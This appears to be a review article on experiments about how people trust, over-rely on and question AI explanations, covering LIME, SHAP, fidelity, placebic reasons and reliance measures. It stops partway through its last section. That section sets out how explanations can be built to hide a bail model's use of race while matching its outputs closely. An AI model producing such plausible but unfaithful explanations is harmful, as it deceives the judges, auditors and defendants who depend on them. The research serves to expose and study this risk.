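# How people are misled by, over-trust and question AI explanations: the experimental evidence

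## What an explanation system is and how its effect on people is measured

An explanation system is any tool or model that gives people reasons for an AI's output. A bank may list the facts that counted most against a loan applicant, a court may want to know why a defendant's risk score is high, and a chatbot may write out the steps that led to its answer. Demand for such reasons grew as machine learning moved to models that nobody can read directly. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) date explainable AI as an organised research field to 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA launched a funding programme for it and the European Union adopted a data protection law that they read as creating a right to explanation. Much of the research since then scores explanations by computation, but finding out whether an explanation helps a person understand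 or decide takes experiments on people.

### Kinds of explanation

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant on bail may use a model that predicts whether the defendant will be arrested again. The model may be a black box, meaning that the user cannot see or follow how it works. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because a company keeps it secret. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes in more than 130 factors.

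A glass-box model is simple enough to read directly. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. Another kind of glass-box model is the generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. A points system is a simple case. One of Rudin's examples adds a point if the person was released between the ages of 18 and 24, subtracts a point if they were released at 40 or over, and converts the total into a risk of arrest from 11.9% to 95.3%.

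For a black box, the judge needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. A very common type, feature attribution, scores how much each input, or feature, contributed to an output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME. It makes many copies of the defendant's record, each with some entries removed at random, and runs the black box on them. It then fits a simple weighted sum of a handful of features to the results, counting the copies closest to the real record most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* measures how badly *g* matches the black box *f* near this case, π defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity. Because *g* is fitted near this defendant's record, it may match the black box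 badly for another defendant.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores each feature using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. Suppose a model puts the average defendant's risk at 20%. Adding one defendant's age alone raises the figure to 35%, adding their criminal record alone raises it to 30%, and adding both raises it to 60%. Age adds 15 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is 22.5. The record adds 10 or 25, so its score is 17.5. The two scores sum to 40 points, the full difference between 20% and 60%.

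The calculation requires choosing a value to give the model for each feature treated as "absent". Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) describe two common methods in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Conditional SHAP uses values typical of people who share the known features, so it can credit a feature that the model never uses but that correlates with one it does use. In the bail case, it could give race a score even if the model gives race no weight. Marginal SHAP ignores those correlations. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends marginal SHAP when the aim is to explain the model itself. In its test on real loan data, resetting features in the order of their marginal scores sharply changed applicants' predicted risk of default.

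A rule summary is a short list of if-then rules that imitates a black box over many cases. It can look exactly like the Florida rule list, but the black box still makes the predictions. The model itself or a separate text generator can also write an explanation as free text. A reasoning trace is step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

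Fidelity is how often an explanation, when used as a model, gives the same outputs as the model it explains. If a rule summary agrees with the model on 90 of 100 defendants, its fidelity is 90%. Rudin objects that such a summary is still wrong for one defendant in ten, and a judge cannot know which one. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

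High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Rudin imagines a black box that uses age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a summary that used race instead could reproduce most of the outputs while misdescribing how the model computes them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted COMPAS scores with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. A close match to a model's outputs does not guarantee equal accuracy either. In the regression tasks of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear stand-ins closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the real data worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than an ordinary linear model trained on the same data.

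An explanation can also be true but too incomplete for a person to work out the system's output from it. A judge who was told the two factors that weighed most in a 130-factor score, for example, would often fail to reconstruct the score from them, even if those two factors were correctly identified.

A plausible explanation need not reflect the model's computation at all. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of text generators that learn from explanations people have written. The training rewards text that resembles a human reason but doesn't require it to match the model's computation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who takes it as the model's real reasoning. A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but contains no information, such as "the risk is high because the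 model rated it high". A misleading explanation leads people to judge a model differently than they would if they saw the model itself, and researchers have deliberately built such explanations for a bail model.

Faithful explanations can also be implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. The explanation was implausible because the classifier relied on accidents of formatting, and a more convincing explanation would have hidden that fault.

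Researchers can compute fidelity by counting how often the explanation's predictions match the model's. When an explanation can't make predictions itself, they may ask people to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, although people's scores on such tests of understanding have not predicted how well they decide with an AI's help. Faithfulness is harder to measure because no one has a list of the model's true reasons to check against. Researchers commonly delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts these tests by whether they catch important features that the explanation missed, unimportant ones that it included, or both.

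Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because someone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and need no explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject the cases with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the same caution to glass-box models, arguing that the claim that these models are readable still needs testing.

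### Trust, reliance and the standard experiment

Trust is a person's attitude to a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is what a person does with AI advice, and researchers measure it by whether the person follows it. A judge may distrust a risk score but follow it anyway because the court's schedule leaves no time to think. In an experiment from the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

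*A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) gives the usual definitions, in which over-reliance is following wrong AI advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct AI advice. To observe both, an experiment needs cases with known answers and an AI that gets some of them wrong.

In the standard design, people judge each case alone, then with AI advice, then with the advice and an explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, paying 27 people for correct answers to visual puzzles. Participants got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or text from a language model. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, rose only with the explanation: it was 3.66 alone, 3.61 with the answer, and 3.81 with the explanation. Without the middle stage,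 researchers would have credited the explanation with an improvement in accuracy that came from the answer.

Many experiments put different people in each condition instead. In both designs, researchers compare the accuracy of people using AI with that of people alone and the AI alone, hoping the team beats both. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) note in *Does More Advice Help?* that teams often fall short, and they name inappropriate reliance as a primary reason.

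### Why more reliance need not mean better decisions

Take 100 yes/no cases, of which the AI gets 70 right. The numbers below are invented, and the half-cases are averages over many people.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 70 | 56 (80%) | 63 (90%) |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 30 | 15 (50%) | 22.5 (75%) |
| All advice followed | 71 | 85.5 |
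| Correct decisions | 71 | 70.5 |

In a yes/no task, a person who rejects wrong advice is automatically right, so the number of correct decisions is the right advice followed plus the wrong advice rejected. That is 56 + 15 = 71 without explanations and 63 + 7.5 = 70.5 with them. With explanations, people follow the AI far more often but decide slightly worse, because lower under-reliance adds seven correct decisions and higher over-reliance removes 7.5.

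Whether explanations appear to help depends on how often the AI errs. If people's behaviour stays the same and the AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, explanations raise the score from 77 to 83.5. If the AI is right on only 60, they lower it from 68 to 64. Experimenters often set the AI's error rate themselves by choosing which cases to show, so the measured effect of explanations partly reflects the mix of cases. Even when the AI is right on 90 cases, the score with explanations is lower than the 90 a person would get by following every piece of advice.

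A reliance rate alone is a poor guide to accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. The people's accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates two losses, measured against an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information: one from following the AI at the wrong overall rate, and one from failing to tell cases apart. In the table, the gap between how often people follow right and wrong advice shrinks from 30 points to 15 with explanations, so explanations have made people worse at telling the two apart.

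In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so these gains are not evidence that the explanations helped people spot errors.

Explanations can help people both accept an AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. In another of their studies, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. Explanations from a language model raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, they raised the share of cases in which people rejected its answer and found the correct one from 27.5% to 47.5%. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%,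 above the AI's 60%. However, the groups had only 20 people each, and even with explanations, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. One plausible reason for the improvement is that a reader can check a verbal argument against the question, which is harder to do with a description of a visual pattern.

### How researchers choose their measures

People can agree with an AI's advice without being influenced by it. If a judge and a risk model both favour release from the start, the judge's final decision doesn't show whether the judge relied on the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches. When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, relative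 self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their answer, so a perfect user scores 1 on both measures.

Agreement rates can hide this difference, even among professionals. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely between the studies.

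Researchers have not settled on a standard set of measures. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) found experiments scattered across research communities, with different tasks, forms of assistance and metrics. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, screened 729 search results and kept the 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. This imbalance matters because a person who rejected all advice would show no over-reliance. Ten studies used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. The 22 studies are also the more careful ones, because the review excluded any that measured only trust, agreement or switching.

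Twenty of the 22 studies asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's. This lets researchers see when people switch answers, but it also changes the behaviour under study, because having to answer first is a kind of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept AI advice. Over-reliance may well be higher with everyday tools that show the advice immediately. Twenty studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, a companion review by Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), concludes that the field largely overlooks realistic decisions.

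Most work on explanation methods is never tested on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had phrases in their titles or abstracts that suggested a test on people, and 128 (0.7% of the total) included one. That figure is probably too low, because the search covered phrases such as "user experiment" and "human evaluation" but left out "user study", a common name for such work. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences tested with users.

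Some of the 128 tests were limited or poorly reported. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. In many, participants were asked little more than whether they found the output explainable, yes or no, which measures plausibility.

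## Evidence before 2020 that weak reasons persuade and clear models do not prevent errors

Long before explainable AI became a research field, psychologists had cast doubt on whether people respond to the content of a reason and whether they know how much they have understood. Both doubts are reasons not to treat people's judgment that an output seems explainable as good evidence that they understand it.

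### The photocopier experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, introduced the idea of a "placebic", or empty, reason with an experiment at a library photocopier in New York. An experimenter waited until someone had put their papers on the machine and then asked to use it first. Some of the 120 people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", and the rest heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

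| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues explained the top row by a learned script of complying when someone asks a favour and gives a reason. People who follow the script notice that a reason was given but don't weigh it. When the favour is larger, they start to pay attention, and the empty reason stops working. For small favours, the two groups that heard a reason agreed significantly more often than the group that heard none, but for large favours, the advantage of the real reason was not statistically significant.

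Popular accounts of the experiment usually leave out the bottom row. In *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) pooled the two rows and got agreement rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The empty reason's advantage of 12.5 points has a standard error of 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. For small favours, the advantage is 33 points with a standard error of 14, which is better evidence, but it comes from only 30 people. Gelman also calculated that the data are too noisy to show that the empty reason works better for small favours than for large ones.

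He found one partial replication, which Folkes published in 1985. In her photocopier studies, the quality of the reason mattered, as people agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick". Folkes did not reproduce the 1978 result, although she used different wording and conditions. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one their experiment became famous for. The experiment still suggests a hypothesis worth testing on AI explanations, that an empty reason may be enough when little is at stake.

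### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil showed that people overrate their understanding of everyday devices. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of the items, participants explained in writing, step by step, how one cause leads to the next, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

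Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of mechanisms higher before trying to explain them than afterwards, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully account for it.

This finding has held up better than the photocopier result. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. The cause of the illusion is less certain. The usual account is that trying to explain a zipper makes people notice the gaps in what they know about zippers. But according to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion, which this account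 does not easily explain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts work.

An explanation system could produce the same confusion, because someone who can read a chart of influential features may mistake that skill for knowledge of the model. Later experiments did find the illusion in users of SHAP. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that easy access to answers from search engines and AI may enlarge the illusion, partly because people can mistake a shallow explanation from an authoritative source for a deep one. If researchers ask users whether they understand a model but don't have them explain it or predict its output, they collect only the inflated first rating.

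### Expert systems and the assumption behind LIME

Researchers had tested computer-generated reasons on people well before LIME and SHAP. Many expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, gave advice by applying if-then rules drawn from human specialists. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) compared how 84 people saw advice from expert systems and from human advisers. People thought the expert system was more objective and more rational than a human adviser who gave the same argument. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. These answers show what people thought of the advice, but not whether they would rely on it.

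Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, studied people who agreed with an expert system that was wrong. He drew on the elaboration likelihood model, a social psychology theory of persuasion in which people sometimes weigh an argument and sometimes rely on cues such as who is making it. A computer's reputation for objectivity could be such a cue, and a user who relies on it has little reason to read the argument closely.

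Machine-learning researchers mostly assumed that users would read the explanations. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, write that much of the field, including the LIME paper, assumes that more faithful explanations help people use models better. On this view, people should trust a model's predictions more if an explanation shows that it relies on relevant features, and less if it relies on noise. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier, which highlights words such as "Posting", is meant to work this way. Ribeiro and colleagues also had some evidence from users, who picked the better of two models with 90% accuracy when they saw LIME's explanations. However, someone asked to choose between two models is already looking for faults, whereas a judge or doctor with a single model has to decide case by case whether to follow it.

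Miller and colleagues objected in 2017 that researchers were designing explanations for themselves. The person who builds a text classifier knows why the word "Posting" is a warning sign, but a user who has never trained a model may not.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, also argued that users' behaviour, rather than a modeller's intuition, should decide whether a model is interpretable. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used a glass-box model, whose workings can be shown directly, so an inaccurate explanation of the model could not account for any failure to use it well.

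The task was to estimate what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. A simple version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version added six features, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. In the first experiment, 1,250 people either had no model or saw the two-feature or eight-feature model, with its workings visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two versions gave the same predictions after rounding, except for one apartment near the end, so the groups with a model differed only in how it was presented.

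People first practised on ten apartments and saw the real prices. For each of 12 new apartments, those with a model then guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The guess measured how well a person could anticipate the model, which is called simulation. The distance between the model's prediction and the person's own estimate measured reliance.

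The clear two-feature model was easiest to simulate, as the researchers had expected. But on the ten ordinary apartments, people followed it no more closely than the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.5). People with a model estimated prices better than people without one, but on average they would have done even better by copying its predictions. They reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference had no visible effect on their estimates and did not recur in the second experiment.

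The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a large mistake. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who had a model overestimated the price compared with people who had none. Those who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated figure than those who could not (p = 0.003).

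The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. People without a model estimated its price best, and those with a clear model did worse than those with a hidden one. But the groups did not differ reliably in how far they moved from the model's prediction for this apartment, so the evidence that transparency does harm is stronger for the more extreme case.

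A second experiment, with 750 new people, divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to the US median. The results were similar, so unfamiliarity with New York prices did not explain them. In both experiments, people who saw the clear eight-feature model, which put the most information on the screen, were the worst at simulating it, strayed furthest from its predictions on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

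The third experiment, with 1,000 people, asked for estimates of all 12 apartments before mentioning any model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the model's prediction that the person then moves:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $700,000, sees a prediction of $900,000 and settles on $800,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. Average weights for the clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model did not differ reliably. It also made no difference whether participants were told that the hidden model's predictions came from a model or from a human expert. This time, people with a clear model were as good as everyone else at catching the large mistakes.

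Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw two possible reasons for the change. The first was information overload. People looking at a display full of coefficients might not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom, and estimating the price before seeing the model would make them look at the apartment first. The second was anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they can already see. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those with a clear model guessed its prediction accurately, so for the odd apartments the number on the screen was far too high. In the third experiment, they saw their own earlier estimate of the price instead.

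The fourth experiment tested these explanations. Its 800 participants used only the two-feature model and did not guess its predictions, which removed that anchor. Half saw a message in red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to its overly high predictions for both unusual apartments than people with the hidden model did (p < 0.001), so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole cause. With the message, the two groups did about equally well.

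The result is consistent with information overload but does not establish it. The clear model in this experiment had only two features and three numbers, which is not much to take in. People may have noticed the three bathrooms, seen that the model added $350,000 for each one, and accepted that as a reason for the high price. The warning would have helped in that case too, because they would have learned from it that the bathrooms were a problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured people's estimates but not their attention, so either explanation could be right.

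They also point out that they designed the misleading apartments from the model's coefficients, which showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Transparency helped people who were looking for a fault in the model, even though it hindered people who were estimating prices. The experiments tested only lay users, with one kind of model and one familiar subject, so doctors or judges might behave differently.

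### Whether people notice bad explanations

A bad explanation of a model might do harm even when a true one would not help. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted the photocopier experiment to a mock-up of a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten were told that the app used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and saw its level of certainty for each recommendation.

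Two of the ten people without explanations agreed with the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight people in each group that saw explanations thought the explanations' scope and content were just right. Eight people with empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six with real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

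With ten people per group, a split as uneven as none against four would arise by chance about 9% of the time. All the participants had a background in IT. The empty explanations were not completely empty, because one included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The people without explanations saw the recommendation but not that promise, and all four who chose the salad after empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother. Eiband and colleagues usefully recommend that later experiments compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none, because researchers may otherwise attribute an effect to an explanation's content when it comes from the form.

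Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found people less easily satisfied. Their participants, 286 after exclusions, sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, first alone and then with a classifier's labels. The tweets were the same both times, although the instructions called the second set "very similar". One classifier was right 97% of the time, another 76%, and a third, which the researchers had trained on reversed labels, 3%. Some participants saw highlights on the four words in each tweet that mattered most to the classifier, others saw highlights on four random words, and others saw no highlights.

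To check fidelity, the researchers ran each classifier on the four highlighted words alone. It gave the same label as for the whole tweet at least 97% of the time with the decisive words, and 72% to 77% of the time with random words. Guessing would give about 50%, so the random highlights were poor explanations but still carried some information. The table shows people's trust, averaged over a questionnaire, and how often they switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one when they had the chance.

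| Classifier's accuracy | Measure | Decisive words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Stated trust | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 97% | Switched to a wrong label | 36% | 17% | 6% |
| 76% | Stated trust | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 76% | Switched to a wrong label | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 3% | Stated trust | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3% | Switched to a wrong label | 7% | 7% | 9% |

The classifier's accuracy affected stated trust more than the highlights did. Neither kind of highlight raised stated trust in any classifier, including the worst one. Random highlights significantly lowered trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy, which made three or four mistakes in each set of tweets.

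People's behaviour did not match their reported trust. With the best classifier, participants who saw no highlights reported the most trust but were the least likely to accept its mistakes. Those who saw the words that actually determined its decisions accepted its mistakes 36% of the time. This may be a serious case of a faithful explanation increasing over-reliance, but the evidence is limited because the best classifier made at most about one mistake per participant and each condition had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable.

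Chu and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,058 people guessing ages from photographs. Most saw a model's prediction, and some also saw a heat map of the parts of the photograph that supposedly influenced the prediction. Faithful maps tended to mark the eyes and the lines of the face. One kind of faulty map came from a different model, trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with age, and often marked the background. Another kind marked random patches near the edge of the picture. All predictions came from the same model, so any difference between the groups shown different maps was due to the maps.

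People who guessed alone were off by 10.0 years on average, and those who saw the model's prediction were off by 8.4. Adding a map made no reliable difference. The average error was 8.0 years with faithful maps, 8.5 with background maps and 8.7 with random ones. It was also 8.0 when the model was given a name, Pat, and a cartoon face.

Chu and colleagues measured trust by the distance between a person's guess and the model's prediction, though this distance actually measures reliance. Neither kind of faulty map reliably increased it. The study could have missed a moderate effect, since its margin of error includes an increase of up to 1.5 years with random maps, from a baseline of 3.7. The faulty maps also did not protect people from bad predictions. When a person's own guess was good and the model's was poor, seeing the prediction raised the average error by 1.1 years without a map and by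 1.2 years with a background map.

Some participants clearly saw the problem. One complained that the highlighted areas were "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another noted that the model did a poor job of recognising faces, but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right. When asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and reasonable, people rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 and the faithful ones 5.37.

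The three studies differ on whether people notice bad explanations. Eiband's participants were as content with empty reasons as with real ones, Papenmeier's trusted a mediocre classifier less when its highlights made no sense, and Chu's rated faulty maps only slightly lower. The results probably differ partly because some explanations were easier to check than others. An empty reason about a diet app contains no false claim to notice. Anyone who reads a tweet can see that the highlighted words have nothing to do with why it is offensive, and with the 76% classifier people could also see wrong labels beside the senseless highlights. In the age task, no one learned the right answer, and a prediction that is a few years off still looks sensible.

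The findings differ less on reliance than on stated trust. People who saw random highlights trusted the 76% classifier less, but they switched to its wrong labels about as often as other participants did. Chu's participants similarly kept using the predictions whatever the map showed. One sign of more independent judgement was that, when a person's first label matched the 76% classifier's wrong one, people with random highlights corrected it 19% of the time, against 9% with the decisive words and 5% with no highlights. Eiband and colleagues could not test this because their app dealt with lunch choices, which have no right answer.

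People who notice a bad explanation can also draw the wrong conclusion about the model. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. People may therefore stop using a good model because its explanations look strange, even when they would have done well to follow it.

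The user's own experience also seems to matter. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (2019), 529 people played a decision game with an assistant that sometimes erred. People who said they knew the task better reported more trust in the assistant but followed it less. Explanations swayed only players who said they barely knew the task, yet showing explanations to players who knew it better led to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically.

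## Explanations built to make people trust a biased model

The bad explanations in the early experiments were random, empty or borrowed from another model, and no one had designed them to win approval. A company that wants a court to adopt a biased risk model can instead search for an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs but leaves out whatever would make people object. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) worked out when such explanations exist, built some for a bail model and tested them on law students.

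### How a perfect match can mislead

Call the black box *B* and the explanation *E*. Here *E* is a simple model, such as a rule summary, that makes predictions of its own. Its relative error measures how badly it matches the black box:

*L*(*E*, *B*) = average of ℓ(*E*(*x*), *B*(*x*)) over all cases *x*

In the simplest version, ℓ is 1 when the two predictions for a case differ and 0 when they agree, so the error is the share of cases where they differ. Fidelity is 1 − *L*(*E*, *B*).

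A user sees an explanation *E* of a model *B* and decides whether to trust *B*. Lakkaraju and Bastani call *E* misleading if that decision differs from the correct one. To predict users' decisions, they divide the features into three groups: desired features, which users expect the model to use; prohibited features, which users expect it to leave out; and features that users don't mind either way. For a bail model, missed court dates might be desired and race prohibited. The theory assumes that users trust a model if they see the desired features and no prohibited ones. When they see only an explanation, its error must also be no larger than some limit, ε_+.

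On this definition, even an explanation with no error can mislead. The proof needs only a desired feature, *x*₁, and a prohibited feature, *x*₂. Both follow a standard bell curve around zero, and they are equal in every case. The black box predicts 1 if *x*₂ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The explanation applies the same rule to *x*₁. Because the features are equal, the predictions never differ, so *L*(*E*, *B*) = 0 and fidelity is 100%. But the explanation mentions only the desired feature, even though the black box depends entirely on the prohibited one. A user who would have rejected the black box after seeing its actual rule accepts it after reading the explanation.

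Real records rarely contain a perfect stand-in for race, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a more general result. An untrustworthy model must have a misleading explanation if

*L*(*E*, *B*) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε_+

In this formula, *E* is the best explanation of the black box when the explanation may use any feature. The term ε_R depends on how well other features can replace the prohibited ones. Suppose someone builds a "clean" model that uses the desired features, leaves out the prohibited ones and otherwise imitates the black box as closely as possible. ε_R is the share of cases on which the clean model and the black box disagree. It is small if features such as rent, home ownership and prior arrests together carry most of the information that the black box gets from race. The term ε_A is the extra error that comes from explaining the clean model in terms that users accept. It should also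 be small, because the clean model doesn't use the prohibited features.

The formula adds up disagreements. The explanation *E* disagrees with the black box on a share *L*(*E*, *B*) of cases, so it disagrees with the clean model on at most *L*(*E*, *B*) + ε_R. The best explanation of the clean model disagrees with that model no more than *E* does, and limiting it to acceptable features adds ε_A. Comparing the result with the black box instead of the clean model adds ε_R again. With invented values of 2% for *L*(*E*, *B*), 3% for ε_R and 1% for ε_A, the acceptable explanation disagrees with the black box on at most 9% of cases, so anyone satisfied with 90% fidelity would accept it.

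Requiring higher fidelity therefore protects users only if the permitted features are poor substitutes for race. Otherwise, an explanation can pass almost any fidelity test without mentioning race.

### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who had at least some knowledge of bail decisions. The students looked through 37 features in records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009, and marked which features a risk model should use and which it should omit. The clear choices were to omit race and gender and to use past jail terms and past failures to appear in court.

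The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender but ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. It correctly predicted whether new defendants would flee or commit another crime in 83% of cases. They made it a short list of rules so that some participants could read it directly. Among Black defendants, it predicts high risk for men who pay no rent and for anyone who has no college education and lives without a partner. For defendants who are not Black, it predicts high risk only if they have a prior felony and an active criminal status.

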